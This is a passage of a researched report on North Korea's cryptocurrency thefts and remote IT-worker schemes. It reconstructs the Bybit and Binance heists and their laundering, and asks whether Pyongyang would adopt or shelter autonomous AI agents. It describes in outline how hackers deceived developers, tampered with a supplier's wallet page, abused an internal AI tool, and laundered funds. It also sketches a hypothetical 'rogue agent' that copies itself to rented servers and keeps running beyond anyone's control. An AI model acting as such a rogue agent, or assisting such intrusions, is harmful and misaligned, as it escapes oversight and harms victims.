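# North Korea's cybercrime and IT-worker schemes, and whether the state would use or shelter autonomous AI agents

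## North Korea's online income and the question of autonomous agents

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), earns a large share of its foreign currency over the internet. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, digital money whose transfers are recorded on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. Its IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or borrowed identities and hand most of their pay to the state. Governments that track the money say it helps pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Both schemes need skilled people whom the state trusts, and AI systems can now do some of their work. This makes it a practical question what North Korea would do with AI that works largely on its own.

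### Sanctions and the move online

Between 2006 and 2017, the UN Security Council passed ten resolutions against North Korea's weapons programmes. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in the same period, according to a count published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The oldest measure, an assets freeze from 2006, requires every UN member to block the funds of listed North Korean bodies and anyone acting for them. In 2016 the Council added North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency and its munitions department to the list. In 2017 it banned joint ventures with North Korean entities and barred countries from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory. Host countries had until 2019 to send these workers home, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

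*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) is the fullest public account of what North Korea did next. It comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that report on sanctions evasion. The MSMT dates the turn to cryptocurrency theft to around 2017, when North Korea's economy was getting worse, sanctions were getting tighter, and the cryptocurrency industry was growing fast with immature regulation and weak security. A body on the UN sanctions list has trouble keeping money in a foreign bank, but it can hold and send cryptocurrency without one. Similarly, a remote programmer needs no work permit in the country that pays him.

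The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 better explain why North Korean hackers moved from banks to cryptocurrency, and the scale of their theft, than why they began stealing. They were already robbing banks, and took $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016, before most of the harsher resolutions. The MSMT found that cryptocurrency theft and weapons sales to Russia together made up most of North Korea's foreign currency earnings in 2024. It also found that, because of these two sources, the country's total earnings that year were probably higher than before the expanded sanctions of 2016 and 2017 took effect.

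### The bodies that run it

Units under the military, the ruling party and several ministries do this work. Their lines of command overlap, and they often operate abroad behind front companies. The table lists the main bodies that the MSMT names.

| Body | UN listing | Online work |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance General Bureau | 2016 | Most of the state's hacking expertise, and the units behind the largest cryptocurrency thefts |
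| Munitions Industry Department | 2016 | More IT-worker companies than any other body, through its 313 General Bureau |
| Ministry of Atomic Energy and Industry | 2016 | A computer company with freelance teams in China |
| Office 39, the party office that manages money for the leadership | 2016 | At least one IT-worker team in China |
| Ministry of National Defense | 2017 | IT-worker companies with teams in Russia, Laos, China and Tanzania |
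| Ministry of State Security | none cited | Spying on defectors, plus remote IT work and hacking |
| Ministry of Public Security | none cited | IT-worker teams, and buying and selling technology |

The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, is responsible for most of the cryptocurrency thefts by value. Between 2016 and 2017 it formed a team solely to steal cryptocurrency. Analysts now treat that team as two groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor. TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for the activity behind the largest thefts, and it accounts for about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion that the MSMT counted as stolen between January 2024 and September 2025. One MSMT member state assesses that the leader, Kim Jong Un, probably keeps a direct line to the Bureau for significant operations, extending if necessary to the units that carry them out.

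Newspapers often group all of this under the name "Lazarus Group", a label coined outside North Korea and used loosely. The MSMT uses it only for four groups in the Bureau's 110 Research Institute, roughly where the US Treasury placed Lazarus in 2019 (Financial Express, 2026). An article that blames Lazarus may mean those four groups or almost any North Korean hacker.

North Korea's hackers and IT workers overlap, since some workers on foreign payrolls also steal. The MSMT attributes nine of the 31 thefts on its 2024 list to IT workers. Those nine account for about $23 million, roughly 2 per cent of the year's total.

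The number of people doing this work is harder to establish. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*, put the whole hacking force in the thousands and, citing experts, TraderTraitor at perhaps a dozen members. The latter figure is an outside guess about a secret unit and deserves little weight, but if it is even roughly right, a very small group brings in a very large sum. The state recruits students gifted in mathematics and science and reportedly trains them for three to five years, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026).

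### Who keeps the count

A UN Panel of Experts, set up under a 2009 resolution, investigated sanctions evasion and reported to the Security Council. Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate expired on 30 April. The sanctions remain in force and the Council committee that the Panel served still exists, but the committee was waiting for a chair as of Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In October 2024 eleven countries founded the MSMT to continue the monitoring: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and five European states (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands). It has reported on North Korea's military dealings with Russia (May 2025), on hacking and IT workers (October 2025) and on labourers abroad (September 2026).

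The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is a weaker source than the Panel was. It has no UN mandate, and its members are all governments that want the sanctions enforced. China and Russia, where most of the overseas workers live, are not members. Many of its footnotes cite only information from a participating state, which outsiders cannot check. But it names people, companies and accounts, so its claims are specific enough to dispute. For its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it gave 35 countries advance notice and included the replies that contained new, substantive information. It is reasonable to trust the MSMT on the general pattern and to be more careful with any detail that rests on one unnamed government.

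### How much North Korea steals

The MSMT counted at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in 2024, about 50 per cent more than in 2023, and at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025. Both figures are minimums because the team excluded any theft it could not attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty. The sanctions lawyer O'Kane (2026) noted in *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* that in January 2026 the US State Department put additional thefts since the MSMT's report at $400 million, which took the total for 2025 past $2 billion.

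The figures for 2026 are far larger and come from private firms that trace cryptocurrency. TRM Labs, in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, put the year's total at $7.4 billion by 30 October, or 85 per cent of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks worldwide, up from 7 per cent in 2020. Elliptic's estimate was $7.6 billion, according to Mint's *'Absurd rhetoric and nothing new'*. Chainalysis put the North Korean share at nearly 89 per cent, up from 15 per cent in 2021, The Korea Times reported.

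These shares depend heavily on single events. One theft, from the exchange Binance in October 2026, supplied about $6.36 billion of the year's total. At the end of June, TRM had attributed $643 million in thefts to North Korea, or 66 per cent of world losses, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. TRM's world total for the year was $8.7 billion in 325 incidents, according to Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026). Excluding the Binance theft from both the North Korean and world totals lowers North Korea's share to somewhat under half. The Bybit theft similarly made up almost nine-tenths of the MSMT's count for the first nine months of 2025. North Korea's annual total depends mostly on whether one or two very large operations succeed, so a linear trend fitted to past totals would predict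 very little.

The counts differ because each firm sets its own standard for attributing thefts to North Korea, so one may include a small theft that another leaves out, and because the firms stop counting on different dates. Prices also change by the hour, so even an undisputed theft can have more than one value: the MSMT puts the Bybit loss at $1.4 billion, $1.46 billion and nearly $1.5 billion in different places. Calculating North Korea's share of all thefts adds more uncertainty, because the analyst must also decide what counts as a hack anywhere in the world. The gap between 85 and 89 per cent is about what one would expect from these differences, and it is not important.

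A larger problem is that North Korea does not keep everything it steals. After the Binance theft, private issuers and one network's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion of the proceeds, by TRM's count, and launderers take a cut of whatever gets through. The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft made up about a third of North Korea's foreign currency revenue in 2024, but it uses the value at the time of theft and does not subtract such losses, so the true share was presumably lower.

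Cryptocurrency theft and support for Russia's war in Ukraine are both very large sources of income for North Korea, and in a year like 2026 theft may be the larger. The Korea Times cited an estimate that supporting the war has brought in $22 billion in foreign income since 2022, well above the $12.8 billion that TRM attributes to all North Korean cryptocurrency theft since 2017. That makes it hard to accept a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that described trade with China and even the military relationship with Russia as much smaller than cryptocurrency income. Labourers abroad earned a further $450 million to $800 million in 2025, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

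### How investigators attribute a theft

No one claims responsibility for these thefts, so every total above rests on attribution. Analysts usually start with the blockchain, where transfers stay publicly visible. They can follow stolen coins from one wallet to the next and compare the route with those of earlier thefts. This method is fast. Chainalysis, in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), named TraderTraitor the day after the theft, based on how the funds moved in the first hours. But the ledger records wallets, not names, so two unrelated thieves who hired the same launderer could leave similar trails.

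Malicious software is a second line of evidence. Programmers reuse code and have habits, and one North Korean group became recognisable because it kept writing the word "Jeus" into its programs. Others can copy code, so investigators also look for links between the people, servers and websites behind an operation. In a case from 2024, an MSMT member state identified a manager of IT workers inside North Korea who was developing a fake cryptocurrency game to steal from its players. Microsoft found that a hacking group it tracks as Moonstone Sleet was promoting a malicious game with the same name as the manager's. The match ties the hackers to a known IT-worker network but doesn't establish which part of the state they answer to, and the MSMT still lists their affiliation as unconfirmed.

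Governments also draw on intelligence, and sometimes they publish a conclusion. Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Such notices carry the agency's authority but omit most of the reasoning. Indictments give more detail, because prosecutors must name a person and set out what he allegedly did. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over attacks that included the 2014 break-in at Sony Pictures. He is still on the FBI's wanted list, so no defence lawyer has tested the case against him in court.

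The evidence that North Korea carried out the big thefts is strong, because competing firms and several governments reach that conclusion from partly different material. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, however, because Chainalysis and the security firm Mandiant helped the MSMT compile its list of thefts, so its findings are not independent of theirs. Attributions of smaller thefts also deserve less confidence. For six of the 31 thefts in 2024, the MSMT could name North Korea but no particular group.

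Pyongyang denies the thefts, usually through its foreign ministry. In March 2026 the ministry called the American accusations slander, Financial Express reported. After the Binance theft, the leader's sister, Kim Yo-jong, responded herself. Mint, citing state media, reported that she dismissed the FBI's finding as "absurd rhetoric and nothing new". She had never before directly responded to an international accusation of cybercrime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim Yo-jong rejects U.S. hacking allegations but leaves door open to dialogue*. She also pointed to Washington's plan to keep confiscated cryptocurrency as a strategic reserve, which hints at a motive for the accusation but does not address the evidence.

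North Korea disputes accusations of theft, but it does not deny sending workers abroad. In September 2026 the foreign ministry called the overseas labour programme legitimate, the MSMT illegal and the UN sanctions invalid, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). Since the government rejects these rules outright, they are unlikely to stop it from using a new tool.

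### Autonomous agents, and what the state could do with them

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program might read the code, run tests, change a few lines, and keep trying different changes until the tests pass, without anyone approving each step. A hacker who asks a chatbot to correct the English in an email is not using an autonomous agent, because the hacker still makes all the decisions.

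A rogue agent is an autonomous agent that keeps running and acting without any person or organisation commanding it. The repair agent would be rogue if it copied itself to a rented server, paid the rent with money it had earned online, and kept operating after the company closed its account. An agent that steals on a criminal's orders is not rogue, however much harm it does, because the criminal commands it.

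A state in North Korea's position could respond to such systems in three ways. First, it could *adopt* them, using agents made by others, such as commercial products from American or Chinese companies. If the best crew really has about a dozen members and a recruit takes years to train, the shortage of skilled, trusted people limits how many operations the state can run at once, and agents might ease that limit. North Korea's hackers probably already use some AI. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that TraderTraitor's recent techniques suggest ample use of it. But he also called the human side of the deception the group's "bread and butter", and it is unclear how much of that an agent could take over.

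North Korea could copy autonomous agents by building its own or by running copied models on its own machines. The easiest models to use are open-weight ones, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Running such a copy requires chips, electricity and engineers, but not an account that a foreign company could close.

The state could also *shelter* an agent, which means knowingly hosting one that it does not command. This definition excludes an agent that hides unnoticed on a North Korean server, as well as one that takes orders from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which would be a tool. Adopting or copying an agent would give the state more of what it already has, but sheltering one would require one of the most controlling governments in the world to leave something running that it could not direct, presumably in return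 for money or skill. Few published sources consider this possibility, so any answer has to rely on inference from how Pyongyang has treated people and programs that it did not fully control.

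## The Bybit theft of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about 401,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The ether was worth roughly $1.5 billion at the time, according to Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack*. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until the Binance theft of October 2026. Investigators have reconstructed most of the Bybit operation, including the parts that relied on deception.

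### A wallet that several people had to open

Each cryptocurrency address has a private key, a long secret number that lets anyone who has it spend the money there. An exchange needs some keys on computers connected to the internet to pay customers who withdraw, but a hacker who breaks into those computers can steal the money those keys control. Exchanges therefore tend to keep a working balance in an online "hot wallet" and most of their reserves in a "cold wallet", whose keys stay offline except when the exchange moves funds.

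Bybit added a second protection, *multi-signature approval*, which requires a set number of people to each approve a transaction with their own key. The MSMT reports that the Indian exchange WazirX, for example, needed four signatures to move money out of its cold wallet, three from its own staff and one from an outside company that helped guard its funds. Bybit's signers included its chief executive, Ben Zhou, according to *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In theory, a thief would have to steal several keys or corrupt several people.

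On Ethereum, a wallet like this is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that automatically carries out a valid instruction if enough people have signed it. The program cannot check whether the signers understood what they approved. Bybit's signers read their instructions on a web page belonging to Safe{Wallet}, a free product from an outside supplier. CSIS noted, citing the New York Times, that Bybit kept using the product despite knowing that it did not work with another of the company's security services.

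### The developer at the supplier

Earlier in February, a member of TraderTraitor collected information about Safe{Wallet} and examined the address that the group later emptied, according to the MSMT. The group then sent targeted emails to one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers. The MSMT thinks the hackers probably posed as recruiters and sent him malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test. Programmers expect to run code when they apply for jobs, so the request would not have seemed strange.

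The MSMT's "likely" is appropriate because the hackers destroyed some of the evidence. Safe{Wallet}, which investigated with the security firm Mandiant, reported that they had erased traces of their activity, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The investigation established that the hackers had compromised the developer's laptop and taken his session tokens, which are temporary credentials that keep a user logged in to a cloud service. With these tokens, they could enter the supplier's cloud account without passing its second login check. They worked during the developer's normal hours, which helped them avoid notice, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

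On 19 February the hackers replaced one of the program files behind the supplier's web page, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. The new file worked normally for the supplier's other customers, so they had no fault to report. It also worked normally for Bybit until the exchange next moved money from its cold wallet.

### What the signers approved

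Two days later, Bybit began a routine transfer from its cold wallet to an online one. The signers saw the expected transfer on their screens, but the instruction they approved gave the hackers control of the wallet's smart contract.

Several accounts, including those from the Wilson Center and SecurityWeek, say more simply that the hackers changed the destination of a transfer. The MSMT and NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* describe a handover of control over the wallet, which better explains the size of the loss. If the hackers had only redirected the transfer, Bybit would have lost the sum it meant to move that day, but control of the wallet gave them access to everything in it.

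The signers had one more chance to notice the problem, because they signed with a hardware device, which holds a key and can display what its owner is about to sign. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis said in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. This was careless, but instructions to a smart contract can be hard to read, and the web page they saw looked right.

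Bybit also had an AI system that screened withdrawals for signs of fraud. Oded Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, told Communications of the ACM that such models often look for unusual transaction patterns, so a transaction may appear normal if the attacker has gained access through deception. The system probably had no data from the developer's laptop or the altered web page, where there was evidence of the attack.

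Two minutes after the theft, the hackers restored clean files to the supplier's account, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Sygnia, which Bybit hired to investigate, traced the malicious code to the supplier and found no sign of a break-in at the exchange, as DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported.

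### Moving the money

In its 26 February notice blaming North Korea, the FBI also listed 51 Ethereum addresses connected to the thieves and asked exchanges and other services to refuse money from those addresses. By then TraderTraitor had turned some of the ether into bitcoin and other assets and spread these across thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

Because anyone can watch transfers on a blockchain, the launderers tried to make the trail so long and complicated that nobody could follow it in time to freeze the money. They first swapped the other tokens they had stolen for ether on a decentralised exchange, a platform where people trade without a company in the middle, probably because some tokens can be frozen by their issuers, while no company controls ether. They then split the money among more than 50 wallets, according to CSIS, and later among many more.

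Next the hackers converted most of the stolen ether into bitcoin, 86.29 per cent of it by 20 March, according to Zhou. They moved some of the money through bridges, which transfer value between blockchains, and some through services that swap one currency for another without asking who the customer is. The Wilson Center suggests that they prefer bitcoin because it is harder to trace. An Ethereum address has a running balance, like a bank account, while bitcoin moves in separate pieces that an investigator has to follow one by one.

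The launderers also used mixers, services that pool many people's coins and pay out different ones, which makes it harder to match a deposit with a withdrawal. They then sold coins to individual buyers and apparently had help from professional money launderers in China and Southeast Asia. The Wilson Center describes their method as a flood of thousands of transactions, more than analysts and police can review while the money is still within reach. Brokers and others outside the blockchain then turn the coins into ordinary money.

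The thieves moved very fast at first, laundering at least $160 million, about a tenth of the total, within 48 hours of the theft, according to the estimate CSIS gives. If the ether is valued at its price on the day of the theft, Zhou's figure for 20 March implies that they then laundered an average of nearly $50 million a day for almost four weeks. "Laundered" here does not mean "spent". A thief who swaps ether for bitcoin makes the money harder to trace, but still has to find someone who will buy the bitcoin with dollars or yuan.

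Investigators have three main opportunities to freeze stolen funds: when the thieves swap them for bitcoin, when they swap them for a stablecoin (a token that tracks the value of a currency such as the dollar), and when they cash out at an exchange. Each requires a company to cooperate very quickly. Some refused, including the swapping service eXch, which let the thieves' transactions continue despite Bybit's requests to block them and made hundreds of thousands of dollars from them, CSIS reported.

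### What Bybit got back

Bybit offered 5 per cent of any recovered money to whoever froze it and another 5 per cent to whoever helped trace it. SecurityWeek reported that by the time the FBI published its notice, services had frozen about $42 million, or 3 per cent of the loss, nearly all of it soon after the theft became known. The Block reported a higher estimate from some Ethereum researchers, who thought Bybit had recovered more than $100 million.

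That estimate now looks too high. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that about $48.4 million had been recovered and just over $30.5 million more was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians, together a little over 5 per cent of what it lost. German authorities have dismantled eXch, and German and Swiss authorities disrupted a mixer called Cryptomixer.io, but most of the money had probably moved on by then.

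Bybit announced these figures along with a lawsuit in Washington against North Korea, the Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Lazarus Group. It also obtained a court order that freezes identified stolen assets while the case continues. This seems to conflict with the MSMT's claim that North Korea had converted all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency by September 2025. That claim cannot be literally true, because services froze some of the money within days. But North Korea could have sold the rest for ordinary currency, leaving the coins with the buyers. The court order covers unidentified people who hold or move the funds, some of whom may be such buyers.

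Bybit survived because it could borrow enough to replace the missing ether. It also had to meet a rush of withdrawals. The MSMT puts these at $4 million, but this is almost certainly an error for $4 billion, because the news article it cites has "over $4 billion" in its headline. By contrast, the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin shut down after North Korean hackers took about $308 million from it in 2024. WazirX stopped normal operations after losing 45 per cent of its users' assets the same year.

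### Why it worked

The MSMT sees the same strengths in the thefts from DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and Bybit: patience, skill at deception, and a good understanding of how companies depend on other companies' software. Each time, TraderTraitor went through a supplier that helped the exchange look after its cryptocurrency. It stole at least $2 billion in total across the three thefts.

The hackers showed the most patience in the DMM case. One of them, posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn, persuaded an employee of Ginco, which provided DMM's wallet software, to open files for a supposed pre-interview test. The group waited a few months before using this access to alter the exchange's transaction requests. The Bybit operation took less than three weeks from the first emails to the theft. There, the hackers showed patience mainly by waiting in the supplier's account for the right transaction and leaving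 its other customers alone.

The thieves had to deceive the developer and then the signers, and the second deception made multi-signature approval almost useless. Extra signers help if a thief steals one person's key or one employee is dishonest, but much less when everyone reads the same false description on the same web page. It would have been safer for at least one signer to check the transaction with separate software, because the thieves would then have had to compromise two suppliers.

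The WazirX theft of July 2024 had given Bybit some warning. Security researchers who studied it suspected that the signers had approved a change to the wallet's smart contract, thinking it was an ordinary transfer, and investigators found no evidence that hackers had compromised the signers' own devices. If the researchers were right, TraderTraitor used essentially the same trick on Bybit, a much richer target, seven months later. The hackers were skilled, but they also benefited from Bybit's reliance on one web page to protect $1.5 billion. The Wilson Center lists several ordinary precautions that could have stopped the theft, including a delay on large withdrawals and a simulation that shows the result of a transaction before anyone signs it.

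### Which steps needed people

The table separates the work people did from the work software did. The public evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Who or what did the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Studying Bybit's wallet and its supplier | People | MSMT, from one member state |
| Deceiving the developer | People | MSMT, which marks the false job offer as likely |
| Working inside the supplier's account | People, perhaps with tools | Inferred from the targeting and the choice of working hours |
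| Changing the transaction as Bybit signed it | Software that the hackers had planted two days earlier | Investigators' reports |
| Restoring the clean files | Unknown | The two-minute gap would allow either |
| Splitting and swapping the coins | Probably software, with people choosing the routes | Inferred from the speed and number of transfers |
| Selling the coins for cash | People | MSMT, on North Korean laundering in general |

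The repetitive and precisely timed parts were therefore probably already automated, and they needed no AI, since a short program can send a thousand transfers. An autonomous agent might choose routes better than a fixed program, for example by noticing that a service had begun to block the money and switching to another. That would be useful, but TraderTraitor was already moving money faster than anyone could freeze it.

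Laundering still takes knowledge that a good hacker may lack. In March 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million in ether from Munchables, a game on a small blockchain called Blast. The outside services that could move coins off Blast accepted no more than 3 ether at a time, so moving everything through them would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own service made users wait 14 days. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the money the next day. The MSMT concluded that they understood smart contracts better than laundering. An AI agent with the right knowledge might have warned them about these limits before they began, but it could not have removed the limits.

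An agent could save more labour earlier in an operation, when hackers research a target, win someone's trust and find their way around an unfamiliar network. The benefit would depend on which of these tasks it could do well. CryptoCore, TraderTraitor's less sophisticated relative, contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies during 2024. The MSMT lists thefts by CryptoCore worth about $82 million from January 2024 to September 2025, roughly 3 per cent of TraderTraitor's total. The two groups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that sending more false job offers would not by itself produce many more thefts like Bybit.

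An agent would add much more if it could do the skilled work inside a supplier: recognising which file mattered, writing a change that affected only one customer, and going unnoticed for two days. Before the theft, at least one other North Korean group had researched ways to manipulate Safe{Wallet}'s web page. The state may therefore have more promising targets than people able to exploit them. If so, agents that could do this work would let it attempt several such operations at once.

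## The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That is more than four times what Bybit lost. Two days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Token issuers froze nearly half of the money, but the amount North Korea can still hope to spend is more than it had ever stolen in a full year.

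### How the hackers got in

Binance's account of the theft changed during the first week. IT-Online's *Binance pledges to make good on $6,3bn hack* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 30 October, which said that the hackers might have compromised the laptop of a DevOps engineer, who maintains the systems that run a company's software. Binance said that they had submitted unauthorised withdrawals from there, and that it had found no sign of a leaked private key. It later said that investigators had identified other possible points of breach, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

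The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarised a longer report that followed on 3 November. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered installer. The security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but the incident had exposed his role and information about his colleagues. In September the hackers, posing as company executives, approached another employee about a job and gave him a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the devices of two more engineers. One device had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later the hackers deployed their own container and ran the script that began the theft.

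The laptop in the first statement probably belonged to the engineer with that permission. The absence of a leaked key gave little assurance that the funds were safe. An exchange that pays out to customers all day has servers that sign withdrawals automatically, and a thief who can send those servers a request that looks valid can move the money without seeing the key.

Almost all of this comes from Binance, which has an interest in making the attack sound hard to stop. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attack "wasn't one mistake or one breach". But the company had a warning in June, and four months later one engineer's credentials were enough to reach the systems that controlled billions of dollars. Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of them using similar tricks. If that count is roughly right, one success could make up for dozens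 of failed attempts.

Binance has hired outside firms to audit its systems. As of early December, it had not said when they would finish, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026).

### The theft and the freezes

The hackers emptied hot wallets on ten blockchains. On Ethereum, they used 50 approvals prepared in advance to put a Binance wallet under the control of their own program. On the other nine chains, Binance's wallets sent them the money in ordinary signed transfers. TRM Labs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, concluded that the hackers had compromised the systems that sign the hot wallets' transactions. People had done the slow preparation over the preceding months, after which software could carry out the theft.

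Much of the haul was in the two largest dollar stablecoins, issued by Tether and Circle. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main sweep and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which credits TRM for the timing. The thieves had evidently expected a freeze. They sold some of Tether's tokens to market makers, firms that trade in large volumes, and used others as collateral to borrow ether from an automated lending service, which amounts to selling the tokens if the loan is never repaid. By the time TRM published its analysis the next day, the thieves held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer can freeze.

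Services had frozen about 3 per cent of the Bybit money by the time the FBI named the thieves, compared with about 45 per cent of the Binance money. Better coordination helped, but the kind of coin probably mattered more. Bybit lost mostly ether, while Binance's hot wallets held large balances of stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. If the wallets had held the same value in ether and bitcoin, a response within 37 minutes would have saved very little of it.

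### How much Binance lost

Most published totals differ only slightly. TRM gives $6.36 billion, Binance gives $6.34 billion, and Chainalysis rounds to $6.4 billion. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) gives $6.7 billion and attributes that number to the FBI. This is probably a mistake, because the FBI's alert, as quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), gives the total only as "more than $6 billion".

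Estimates of the frozen sum vary more, partly because they measure different things. Binance first said about $3 billion, then reported $2.85 billion "frozen or intercepted" on 3 November. In December Teng gave a range of $2.7 billion to $3 billion. The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department gave a figure of more than $2.9 billion on 23 November, but this covered money that anyone had frozen, seized or returned with American help.

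Freezing a token stops the thief from moving it but does not return it to the owner. Binance recovered nothing until early December, when it received $27.8 million, less than half of 1 per cent of the loss. According to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, this came from BitGo, which issues the stablecoin of a crypto venture backed by the Trump family and can move frozen tokens without the holder's consent. Circle told investigators that it cannot do this with its own token, but it has agreed to issue an equal amount of new tokens to the US government if a court orders the old ones forfeited. Prosecutors asked for such an order on 23 November, covering $1.1 billion at 36 addresses. Coin Insider's *U.S. Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of Over $1.1 Billion* reports that a court had already restrained the same tokens on 12 November. Adding the forfeiture claim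 to the frozen total would therefore count them twice.

Binance's net loss is about $6.3 billion for now, and would fall to roughly $3.5 billion if it recovered all the frozen assets. The company replaced its customers' assets from emergency funds and its own treasury, which left its user protection fund at $500 million, half its target. Customers temporarily lost access to their money. Binance began reopening withdrawals in stages on 1 November, and Financial Watch gives 26 November as the date they resumed, with some networks still closed.

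The table shows roughly where the stolen money was by late November.

| Part of the stolen money | Approximate value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or intercepted | $2.85 billion | Binance, reported by The Block |
| Still in wallets linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | Elliptic, in Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack* |
| In neither figure | $1.1 billion | Subtraction from Binance's total of $6.34 billion |

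Elliptic's figure presumably leaves out the frozen tokens, since they alone are worth more than $2.35 billion. The last row does not measure how much North Korea has cashed out. Some of it was lost to fees and bad exchange rates, some probably reflects a fall in prices, and some may be in wallets that analysts have not yet linked to the theft.

### Turning it into cash

A thief can sell $1 million in ether at the market price, but selling more than $2 billion in ether and bitcoin requires many buyers, and large sales push the price down, an effect traders call slippage. The theft had already lowered the prices of both coins. Bitcoin fell nearly 5 per cent and ether 6 per cent, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

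The first days on Tron, one of the ten blockchains, give some idea of what the laundering cost. An analyst known as SomaXBT calculated that the thieves took about $628 million there and had $249 million left after Tether's freeze. They moved $242 million of this in two days and lost about $22 million, or 9 per cent, to fees, slippage and price changes, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). They were clearly willing to pay to move the money quickly. After the Bybit theft, they took about as long to launder $160 million in total.

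To stop the thieves from moving the stolen funds, the FBI published 628 addresses and asked services to block them. It singled out the operators of THORChain, a network of computers that swaps coins between blockchains without checking who the customer is. Chad Barraford, one of THORChain's founders, replied that the operators had no information that was not already public, and did not commit to blocking anything. A technical fault did more than the FBI's request to slow the thieves that weekend. THORChain refunded a deposit twice, which triggered an emergency pause that shut all users, including the thieves, out of most of its connections. The FBI's list contained no Tron addresses, although about a tenth of the theft took place on that blockchain.

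By late November more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain, according to estimates from Chainalysis and Elliptic in The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*. Elliptic warned that that figure might count some funds more than once. Another $342 million had gone through a coinjoin service, a type of mixer that combines several owners' coins in one transaction. The launderers still have to turn all of this into cash by moving the coins through other services, such as an over-the-counter broker, a dealer who privately swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

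Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the process to take months or even years. It looks likely to take far longer than the 45-day cycle that Chainalysis found North Korea's launderers usually follow after a major theft, according to NDTV Profit's *North Korea Sets Record With $2 Billion Crypto Theft In 2025*. A 45-day cycle would end in mid-December. If the MSMT is right that North Korea had turned the Bybit money into ordinary currency by September 2025, it sold about $1.4 billion in roughly seven months. At that pace, the $2.35 billion that Elliptic can still see would take about a year. This is only a rough guide, because the brokers might handle more if North Korea accepted a worse price. The limit at this stage is the number of people willing to buy stolen coins, and more hackers or better software would do little to raise it.

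### Beside North Korea's economy and weapons

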